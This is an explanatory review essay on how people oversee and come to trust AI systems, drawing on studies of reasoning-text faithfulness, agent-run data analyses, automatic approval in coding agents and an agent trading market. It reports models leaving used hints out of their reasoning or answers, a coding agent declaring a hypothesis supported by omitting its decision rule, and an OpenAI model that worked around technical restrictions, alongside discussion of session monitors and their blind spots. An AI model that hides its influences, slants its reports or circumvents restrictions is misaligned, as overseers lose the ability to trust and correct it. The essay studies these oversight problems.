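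The average combines two very different results. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. People who score below chance are probably following a misleading rule, and a sample question suggests that the rule is to pick the earlier sentence whose content best matches the target sentence. In the question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The natural choice is the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting it made no real difference, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead began a sentence about what to work out first.

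This example also shows the test's limits. Deleting a sentence can change the next sentence without changing the final answer. And if two sentences carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, so the test would miss both even if the model used them. Someone who picks the sentence with the number in it has followed the argument but is wrong about how the model used its own text to produce the next sentence. Levy and colleagues reasonably hold that a text can't explain a model's behaviour to people who make this mistake, but the text may still be useful for other purposes.

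One such purpose is finding mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, inserted single errors into reasoning texts of about four steps and had 50 participants look for them. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the texts without errors. Yet on another problem, they agreed little about which step led most directly to the answer, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging which step mattered requires some knowledge of the model, whereas spotting a wrong sum requires only arithmetic.

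The percentages are consistent with 21 out of 22 faulty texts and 2 out of 26 sound ones, and samples this small give only rough estimates. The format that participants most often named as their favourite (26%), in which the model states a plan and then carries it out, was one of the worst for finding errors, at 57.1%, though this is also a rough estimate.

### What the text leaves out

However well people read a model's reasoning text, they can't find a cause that the model never wrote down. Researchers call reasoning text *faithful* if it reflects what actually determined the answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful text should mention the hint.

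An AI's written reasoning often doesn't reveal what influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, which tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints they had used. For some types of hint, the reasoning text was faithful in as few as 25% of cases. Several newer models do much better in their reasoning text but not in the answers that follow it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Two other models acknowledged it in 97.8% of their reasoning texts but in only 3% and 5.3% of their answers.

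A person who reads only the answer therefore misses a cause that the model wrote down in its reasoning. Opening the reasoning text may not solve this. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the original, and the summary could easily leave out any mention of the hint.

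These rates depend heavily on who or what does the scoring. *Lie to Me* scored its models' texts with two automatic methods, and one rated 69.7% of them faithful overall while the other rated 82.6% faithful. A ten-point difference between two separate studies is therefore not good evidence that faithfulness has risen or fallen.

Models also sometimes keep "reasoning" after they have settled on an answer, according to 2026 research that examined their internal activity. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which reasoning text tended to be faithful when the task was hard enough that the model needed the text to reach the answer. People probably learn least from the text on easy questions, which the model could have answered without it.

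Misreading and omission need different remedies. If developers trained a model to mention every hint, the readers in Levy and colleagues' experiment would still not know which sentences mattered. Teaching readers how models use text might help with that, but they still couldn't detect a hint that the text leaves out.

### Reviewing a finished report

A manager may not care how an AI system reached a result, as long as she can check the result. This works for a sum but less well for an analysis of survey data, because many methods are defensible and they can give different answers.

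In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different beliefs. One of the four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and the others concerned coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. A short paragraph in each agent's instructions stated its belief. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to favour a result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, learning from each round, and then chose one of the 100 to report. The researchers assigned 20 agents to each of two opposing beliefs on each question, which produced 160 reports.

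Agents with a pro-immigration belief usually reported that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with the opposite belief usually reported that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

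People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. For 31 of the 40, or 78%, a majority of the reviewers found no major error in the method. The reviewers often disagreed, and the average reviewer passed only 69%, so the 78% isn't a precise measure of quality. But they passed reports on both sides of each question, and in most cases they found no flaw that would explain why the conclusions differed.

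The cause lay in choices that a finished report doesn't reveal. For example, a researcher can measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country (the stock) or the number arriving over some period (the flow), and both measures are standard. In this dataset, analyses based on stocks mostly gave negative results, while those based on flows were much more likely to give positive ones. A reviewer reading a report based on flows would see a sensible choice, and would notice the problem only if she knew that the agent had also tried stocks and set the result aside. The reviewers received a summary about as detailed as a published paper. It covered the chosen analysis but none of the other 99.

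It doesn't take many attempts to find a preferred answer. On the immigration question, 4,392 of the agents' analyses passed an AI review of their methods, and 71% of these gave a negative estimate. If an agent drew five analyses at random from that pool, the chance that at least one would be positive is

$$1 - 0.71^5 \approx 0.82.$$

With 100 analyses to choose from, an agent is practically certain to have some that show immigration raising support for welfare and others that show it lowering support. Even if none of them has a major error, the agent's choice among them decides which conclusion it reports.

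The logs show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they picked an analysis to report. Two agents looked at almost identical negative results from a simple model. One described the pattern as immigration reducing support for welfare. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and planned to adjust for them. Either comment would look like good practice to someone who read only that one.

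A second experiment on the same immigration question found agents harder to sway. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran newer versions of two coding agents 20 times each. Giving them an anti-immigration belief changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. When explicitly asked for results that supported the hypothesis, one of them, Claude Code, declared it supported in 90% of runs instead of 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. It did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, such as requiring four out of six to be negative and statistically significant.

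The two studies therefore conflict on whether a belief alone can bias an agent's conclusions. The agents in the first study had to pick one analysis out of 100, which gives a belief more opportunity to affect the result, but the studies also used different models. They also call for different kinds of checking. A reader of Claude Code's report could compare the conclusion with the estimates and notice that it doesn't follow from them. That comparison wouldn't help if the report contained only the estimate the agent preferred.

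Human researchers have the same problem. Seventy-three teams analysed this immigration data in the project that first collected it for comparison, and the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. AI agents make the search much faster and cheaper, at about 15 minutes and $1.68 for 100 analyses. They can also keep a complete log, which few human researchers do.

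Miao and colleagues propose that reviewers use agents to run many alternative analyses of the same data and see where the reported result falls among them. They define an *m-value* for a reported result $t_0$,

$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\},$$

where $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those without major errors. If only 1% of these give a result as high as the reported one, $m$ is 0.02. For the immigration question, the whole comparison cost about $100. A low m-value is a reason to ask questions, and it doesn't prove bias, since an analysis may be unusual because it is better than the rest. The comparison also covers only methods that the agents thought of trying. Still, it gives a reviewer something that no amount of rereading would.

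### Watching for rare failures

A supervisor who watches a system work can in principle see everything it does, including what a report would leave out, but watching is difficult because most of the time nothing goes wrong.

Since the Second World War, when British radar operators were missing submarines, psychologists have studied how well people watch for rare events. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. The double steps were simple and the observers knew exactly what to look for, so their attention failed only because they had to watch for something rare.

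More reliable AI systems are harder to understand by watching because they fail less often. Suppose a triage system makes one serious mistake per 1,000 patients. A nurse who reviews 20 of its recommendations a day will see a mistake about once every 50 working days. If the manufacturer makes the system ten times as reliable, she will see one about every 500 working days, or roughly two years, and each recommendation she reviews in the meantime gives her another reason to pay less attention. People reading an AI agent's varied output may stay alert for longer than people watching a dial, but they also see few failures.

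The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a wider version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask people to supervise the machine. The supervisors must take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job demands the most skill. But they lose that skill because the machine does the job every day. Bainbridge noted that the first generation of supervisors had learned the work by hand before automation arrived, but later generations might never learn it.

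She also saw that attention and skill might not be enough. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, the person can't check in real time whether each decision is right, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even a perfectly alert supervisor would have this part of the problem, because it comes from scale and complexity.

Bainbridge's remedies mostly involved giving people something to do. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, the triage nurse could assess some patients herself before looking at the system's recommendation. This would keep her in practice and show her how often she and the system disagree.

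### Learning with an AI's help

Bainbridge worried about people losing skills. A related question is whether people who work with AI assistants acquire those skills in the first place. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested this with professional software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and didn't finish significantly faster. If scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer who worked without AI did better on the quiz than about 77% of those who used it.

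Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the engineers by how they used the assistant. Those who engaged with the material while using AI tended to keep their learning, and the losses came from those who delegated the work to it. This fits the idea that passive use causes the losses. But the engineers chose their own way of working, and the ones who engaged may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

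The same doubt affects much of this research. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but weaker solvers may have asked for help more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that the researchers associate with AI use correlated with slower improvement, except among programmers linked to the most selective contests. The study suggests that those contests, which ban AI, select for people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

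Access to AI can also improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. Those who studied with an assistant did better on a later test taken without it. A single study session raised scores by about one standard deviation, and the assistant added about a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. People with the assistant were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, which may have inflated the result. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

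*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, in which AI assistance improved performance at the time but reduced it afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations. This reduction was largest among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These studies make it fairly likely that how people use an assistant matters more than whether they have one. To establish that, researchers would have to randomly assign how people use an assistant, for instance by giving some of them one that offers only hints.

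All these tests measure what people learned about the task and don't directly measure what they learned about the AI. The two are connected, since a programmer who understands a library can check code an assistant writes with it. But she may still not be able to predict which requests the assistant will get wrong.

### Answering before the AI does

Another way to make people less passive is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs meant to make people think first: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Compared with simply showing people the AI's advice and an explanation, these designs reduced *overreliance*, accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance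 most, and the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which surveys this research, likewise says the method may reduce overreliance but requires more effort.

A person who answers a question before seeing the AI's answer can treat disagreement as a warning. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in $0.7\times 0.8 + 0.3\times 0.2 = 62\%$ of cases, and when they do, they will be right about 90% of the time ($0.56/0.62$). The other 38% are the cases worth rechecking, but she can't pick them out if she sees the AI's answer first and talks herself into it.

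However, she can't tell from the warning who is right. When the two disagree, the AI is right in 63% of cases ($0.24/0.38$), so she would do worse by always keeping her own answer than by always accepting the AI's. Answering first helps only if she has some way to settle the disagreement. This fits an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson that Palod and colleagues mention. Several interventions made people less likely to follow wrong advice from a language model, which can happen just because they trust all its advice less. None of the interventions made them better at telling when to follow it.

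Explanations are supposed to give people grounds to judge an AI's answer. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues got a similar result with language models in 2025, although people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

Palod and colleagues examined which kinds of explanation do this. They showed high-school graduates eight science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of them too hard for the participants to solve. Participants judged whether an AI's answer to each problem was correct and earned a bonus for judging well. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

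| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures partly support this for the one-sided argument but not for reasoning text, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The researchers prefer the two-sided explanation, the only one that reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so that seven-point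 drop could easily be due to chance.

Participants judged the AI's answers less accurately when they found its reasoning text helpful for understanding how it had reached them. In those cases, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and their judgment was correct 55.8% of the time. When they didn't find the text helpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Some of the unhelpful texts were probably poor because the model had gone wrong, so a poor text can help a reader spot a wrong answer, but her feeling that she has understood a text is much weaker evidence about the answer.

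Participants' own knowledge helped them judge the AI's answers more than any explanation did. The researchers asked the few who said they already knew the answer to a problem to write it down before seeing the AI's. When shown only the AI's answer, they judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 47% for people who were less sure or couldn't solve the problem. Writing down an answer first may have helped, but their knowledge is the likelier reason for their success.

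### How far passivity is to blame

In Levy and colleagues' experiment, participants could only read, and they hardly beat chance at identifying what had influenced a model. The researchers knew the right answers because they had deleted sentences and run the model again, which gave them information that reading didn't.

More careful reading would probably not have closed the gap. Du and colleagues measured how much each step in a reasoning text changed the probability that the model would reach its final answer. To estimate this, they stopped the text before and after the step and had the model finish it many times from each point. The importance of a step $a$ that follows the text $s$ is

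$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the share of continuations from $s$ that reach the answer, and $Q(s,a)$ is the share once the model has added the step. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model considered in two separate places that it might have made a mistake. The sentences look equally important. The first left the probability unchanged, and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

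Du and colleagues then had AI judges read the texts and pick out the important steps. The judges don't get bored as Mackworth's observers did, yet they fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Training a judge for the task helped a good deal on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on correct ones. The text seems to contain only part of the information about which steps matter, so even an attentive expert would miss some of it.

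Passive observers are at much less of a disadvantage when they are looking for a mistake in something short. Lim and colleagues' participants only read, and they found nearly every error in plain texts of about four steps. People who know the subject can often judge a short piece of an AI system's work even though they can't tell what produced it, so it is too broad to say that passive observers can't comprehend the system.

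The other half of the claim, that taking part helps, has weaker support. Making people answer before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance, and people who engage with an assistant seem to learn more about their task than those who hand it over. Neither result shows that active users understand the AI itself better. Levy and colleagues' test could settle this if some participants could delete sentences from practice texts and rerun the model. If they then did better than the other participants on new texts that they could only read, taking part would have taught them something general about how the model works.

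The length of a text limits how much of it a person can test this way. Levy and colleagues' method needs $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ reruns to test every earlier sentence against every later one in a text of $n$ sentences, since it skips the sentence directly before each target. A text of 20 sentences needs 171 reruns, which a patient person could manage in a few days. Du and colleagues report that small models in their thinking mode write hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand, on a maths problem. A thousand steps would need 498,501 reruns. Software can do that many, just as it can run 4,392 analyses of immigration data, but the person then receives a summary of what the software found. She is again reading a report and has to decide how far to trust the system that wrote it.

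## How trust is given and withdrawn in real use

Records of use cover people doing their own work, often over months. They can show whether people hand over more decisions as they gain experience, and whether those who hand over more also check less, as Bertino and colleagues feared. They are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody assigned these people to a system or to a way of using it.

Most of these records also come from the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic acknowledges that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of AI labs. Each company sees only its own customers, chooses what to publish, and gains if people seem comfortable with its product.

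### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands. Early in 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

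Users can also interrupt Claude during a turn, the stretch of work between a user's message and Claude's next stop. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users, who also waived approval more often, interrupted around 9%.

Anthropic describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. Its own staff had some reason to trust Claude Code more. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But interruptions did not fall among customers, which suggests that trusting it more did not mean paying less attention.

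Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to interrupt. Someone who approves automatically can only interrupt. A rough calculation shows how much of the rise this could explain. Let $a$ be the interruption rate in sessions with manual approval and $b$ the rate in automatic ones, and suppose that neither changes with experience. Then

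$$0.8a + 0.2b = 5\%, \qquad 0.6a + 0.4b = 9\%,$$

which gives $a = 1\%$ and $b = 21\%$. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons as well. Anthropic suggests that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of how closely users are paying attention. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who watches a whole turn and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching.

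Convenience could explain much of the switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which resembles the declining attention of Mackworth's observers.

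The testers weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval. Still, if people click "yes" almost regardless of the request, switching to automatic approval removes few real checks and saves a lot of clicking.

The curves could rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 100 people start using the product, and 20 always approve automatically while 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 leave and all 20 automatic approvers stay, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%. Departures this uneven probably don't explain the whole rise, but some selection is likely. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Comparing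 the same people's early and late sessions would test this, but Anthropic's post doesn't report such a comparison.

The most direct evidence supports convenience and a change in supervision. Earned trust is also consistent with the gradual rise, and the calculation of when to stop checking gives people a reason to check less after a long run of successes. But the same rise would appear if people were only tired of clicking.

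Automatic approval has since become even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its own automatic-review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. A company can therefore greatly increase measured autonomy by changing a setting, even if users' trust stays the same.

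The programmer Simon Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the new mode's safety.

### Who plans and who executes

People scrutinise plans much more than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission.

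Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

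This partly answers the white paper's question about which decisions a person still makes after many handovers. In this setting, she mostly still decides what she wants. But the 70% may overstate her influence. Anthropic's February study found that when Claude stopped its own work, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A classifier could credit her with a decision when she only picked from a list that Claude had written. Claude's choices in execution can also matter a great deal, such as how a shop's website stores customers' passwords.

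The June report also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Claude took about 5 actions per instruction in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. Part of this gap comes from differences in the work itself. After Anthropic adjusted for factors such as the type and value of the task, each step up the scale added 9% to the number of actions per instruction. Over four steps, that amounts to about $1.09^4 \approx 1.4$ times as many actions for experts as for novices, compared with 2.4 times before the adjustment.

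Experts and intermediate users also got better results than novices. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if its classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, while those rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

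The people who let Claude do the most per instruction tend to know the task well enough to judge the result. This is more reassuring than the white paper's picture of a user who hands over decisions and stops paying attention. However, the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so users may look more expert just because a session went well. Their expertise also may not last. In another Anthropic study, some of the company's own engineers worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

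### Consequential tasks in ordinary conversations

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but users often can't test a chatbot's legal or medical advice that way. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of uses in 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. The Stanford University researchers wrote the questions, while Anthropic supplied the data and ran the analysis. Anthropic could review the work for accuracy and for anything that might breach privacy, reveal confidential information or aid misuse, but otherwise had no say in the findings.

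The study grouped tasks by how reversible they were, who would see the result, and how much an error would matter. Among conversations with a task to assess, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes. Consequential tasks include an email to a client that needs careful wording, and high-stakes ones include a contract that creates legal liability. Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations, but that leaves out the 34% of conversations with no such task. The share of all conversations is

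$$0.66\times 0.56 \approx 37\%.$$

This is still a great deal of work in which mistakes could hurt someone, which counts against earlier research suggesting that people mostly give AI low-accountability tasks. But bringing a contract to a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean letting it decide what the contract says, and the way people treated the output suggests that many kept that decision for themselves. They used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones. Conversations also averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones.

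Shao and colleagues found an exception to this pattern. People significantly reworked the output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. The researchers suggest that oversight might weaken where it matters most. Someone who has received a legal notice may reasonably want to understand it before doing anything else, but if they ask the chatbot to explain its own advice, they are checking that advice against the same source.

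According to the study, people led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. This figure depends heavily on how leading was defined. Claude assigned that label when the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", which doesn't measure how much control the person keeps. Someone who describes her symptoms and then follows whatever advice she gets could count as leading, because the chatbot couldn't have known her symptoms otherwise. This may be why only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance counted as mostly autonomous work by the AI, compared with 58.7% of those about making slides. The study also found that most people stated vague, high-level goals and often asked for the whole result at once, which is hard to reconcile with close direction.

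About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, defined as anything that slowed the user's progress. The causes included vague requests, misunderstandings and errors by the model. In 42% of these cases, the user and the AI both contributed, typically when an unclear request led to a wrong interpretation. Friction gives people a reason to stop relying on a system, but users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of these conversations.

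Friction often led to a clearer request or a better result, especially when people objected to something specific. Challenging the model's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time, and correcting a factual error was productive 76.8% of the time. Rewording a request tended to work less well. These users seem to respond to errors by trying to fix them rather than leaving. But the data don't include people who gave up on Claude before the study began, and the analysis couldn't track anyone who closed a conversation and started again elsewhere.

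### Claude as the judge of Claude's conversations

Claude answered a fixed set of questions about each conversation through Anthropic's analysis tool, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups. Nobody read the conversations for the study, which protects users' privacy but makes errors hard to find.

Before the main analysis, the researchers tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude's answers at first matched theirs 56% of the time, so they revised the wording until every answer matched. Even on ten fresh conversations, a perfect score would be consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 74%, and this score is weaker evidence because the same ten conversations had guided the revisions. WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions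 in its research programme worked on WildChat but gave misleading categories on Claude conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns about two likely errors. If a question requires Claude to make a judgment, it will make one even when the conversation offers no basis for it. Claude also tends to report a problem when asked to look for one. The Stanford questions reduced the first risk by allowing "not applicable" as an answer, but the second could still inflate the amount of friction. Suppose Claude detects every conversation with real friction but also reports friction in one smooth conversation out of five. If $f$ is the true share, then

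$$f + 0.2(1-f) = 0.497,$$

so $f$ is about 37%, well below the reported half. Comparisons between groups of conversations are more dependable than the totals, provided that Claude makes similar errors in each group.

The method can also miss cases where a person trusts a system that has failed her, and this error matters more for trust. If Claude gives a confident wrong answer about tax law and the user accepts it, Claude may later classify the conversation as smooth because it may repeat the mistake when classifying. If a user challenges a correct answer and Claude gives in, the classifier might even label the friction productive. Having tax experts check a sample of answers would help, but the privacy rules that make the study possible don't allow it.

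### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured outcomes more directly, by having AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals over the company's messaging system. As in some experiments on delegation, people couldn't step in once trading had begun.

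Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In the version that determined the real trades, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later exchanged the goods in person. In two of the other versions, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

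Opus users completed about two more deals on average in these mixed markets. Across all four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

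Participants rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage.

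That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the data support. With 28 people, the true share who prefer the Opus results could be from about 41% to 78%. The fairness scale also has a problem, because it runs from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle. If the two ends stand for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's bad purchases would pull the average one way and its bad sales the other. The average could then be close to 4 even if many deals were unfair.

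A seller might miss a poor price because she sees what her agent got for her bike, but not what a better agent would have got. Other errors are much easier to spot, such as when one agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had.

### What satisfaction says about trust

Project Deal comes close to Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust, because Anthropic varied the agents' quality and then asked participants about the results. Participants' satisfaction hardly changed. If they based their trust on satisfaction, that trust would be largely unwarranted on prices.

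Satisfaction may still be a reasonable guide to results that people can judge for themselves. The participants could tell whether their agents had got rid of unwanted belongings and found things they liked. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service, and some of them may have cared more about saving effort than about a few dollars. Their answers show that they were willing to rely on the agents, but not that the agents bargained well. The participants were also volunteers from the company that made the agents, so they may have been easier to please than the public.

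A company that measures success by user satisfaction has little reason to fix faults that its users can't see. A user who decides how much to delegate by how happy she has been with the results likewise has little reason to delegate less because of those faults. To find out whether her AI agent bargains well, she would need prices for comparable items or a second agent's offer.

### Trust withdrawn and restored at OpenAI

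In 2026, OpenAI withdrew trust from one of its own models, which it had built to work autonomously for very long periods. The company had allowed limited, monitored use of the model internally. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model sometimes worked around technical restrictions to finish a task. Tests before deployment hadn't revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access after these incidents.

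Approving actions one at a time is a poor defence against such failures, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something the user would have refused. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it and alert the user. The company also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

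OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and on 20 July reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI restored access to the model and relied on it again, but trusted it less than before, if trust means reliance with little monitoring. In Han and colleagues' game-theoretic model, the trusting player never relaxes again after a defection, whereas OpenAI has already begun adjusting its monitor to interrupt users less.

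OpenAI's account makes a good case for starting with limited access, since the company could stop the model's use before many people depended on it. The evidence for restoring access is weaker. The replays covered known failures, and the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same action again, so a replay without an incident doesn't always mean that a safeguard worked. OpenAI also judged severity itself. It had already seen the model learn the blind spots of an approval system, and a few weeks without a detected incident can't rule out that the model has found some in the new monitor.

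## What people say about trusting AI and what they do

Usage records can show that a person approved everything an agent did, but not whether she trusted it. Surveys can include direct questions about trust, and they also reach people who don't use AI. To find out whether the answers predict behaviour, researchers have compared what people say about an AI adviser with how far they follow its advice.

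### What respondents have in mind

The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. 15% said they trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

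The national sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, so what the question covers matters far more than chance. The other 85% include people who skipped the question or said they didn't know, so they don't all distrust AI companies. The figure is also a poor measure of whether people trust an AI system to do a particular job. A lawyer could trust a chatbot to find relevant cases without trusting its maker to decide what happens to her profession. In the same survey, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 44% thought so about service and support.

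People did not always want to use AI even when they thought it was capable. Nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable. Some may have been protecting their jobs, since 64% of respondents worried about job losses.

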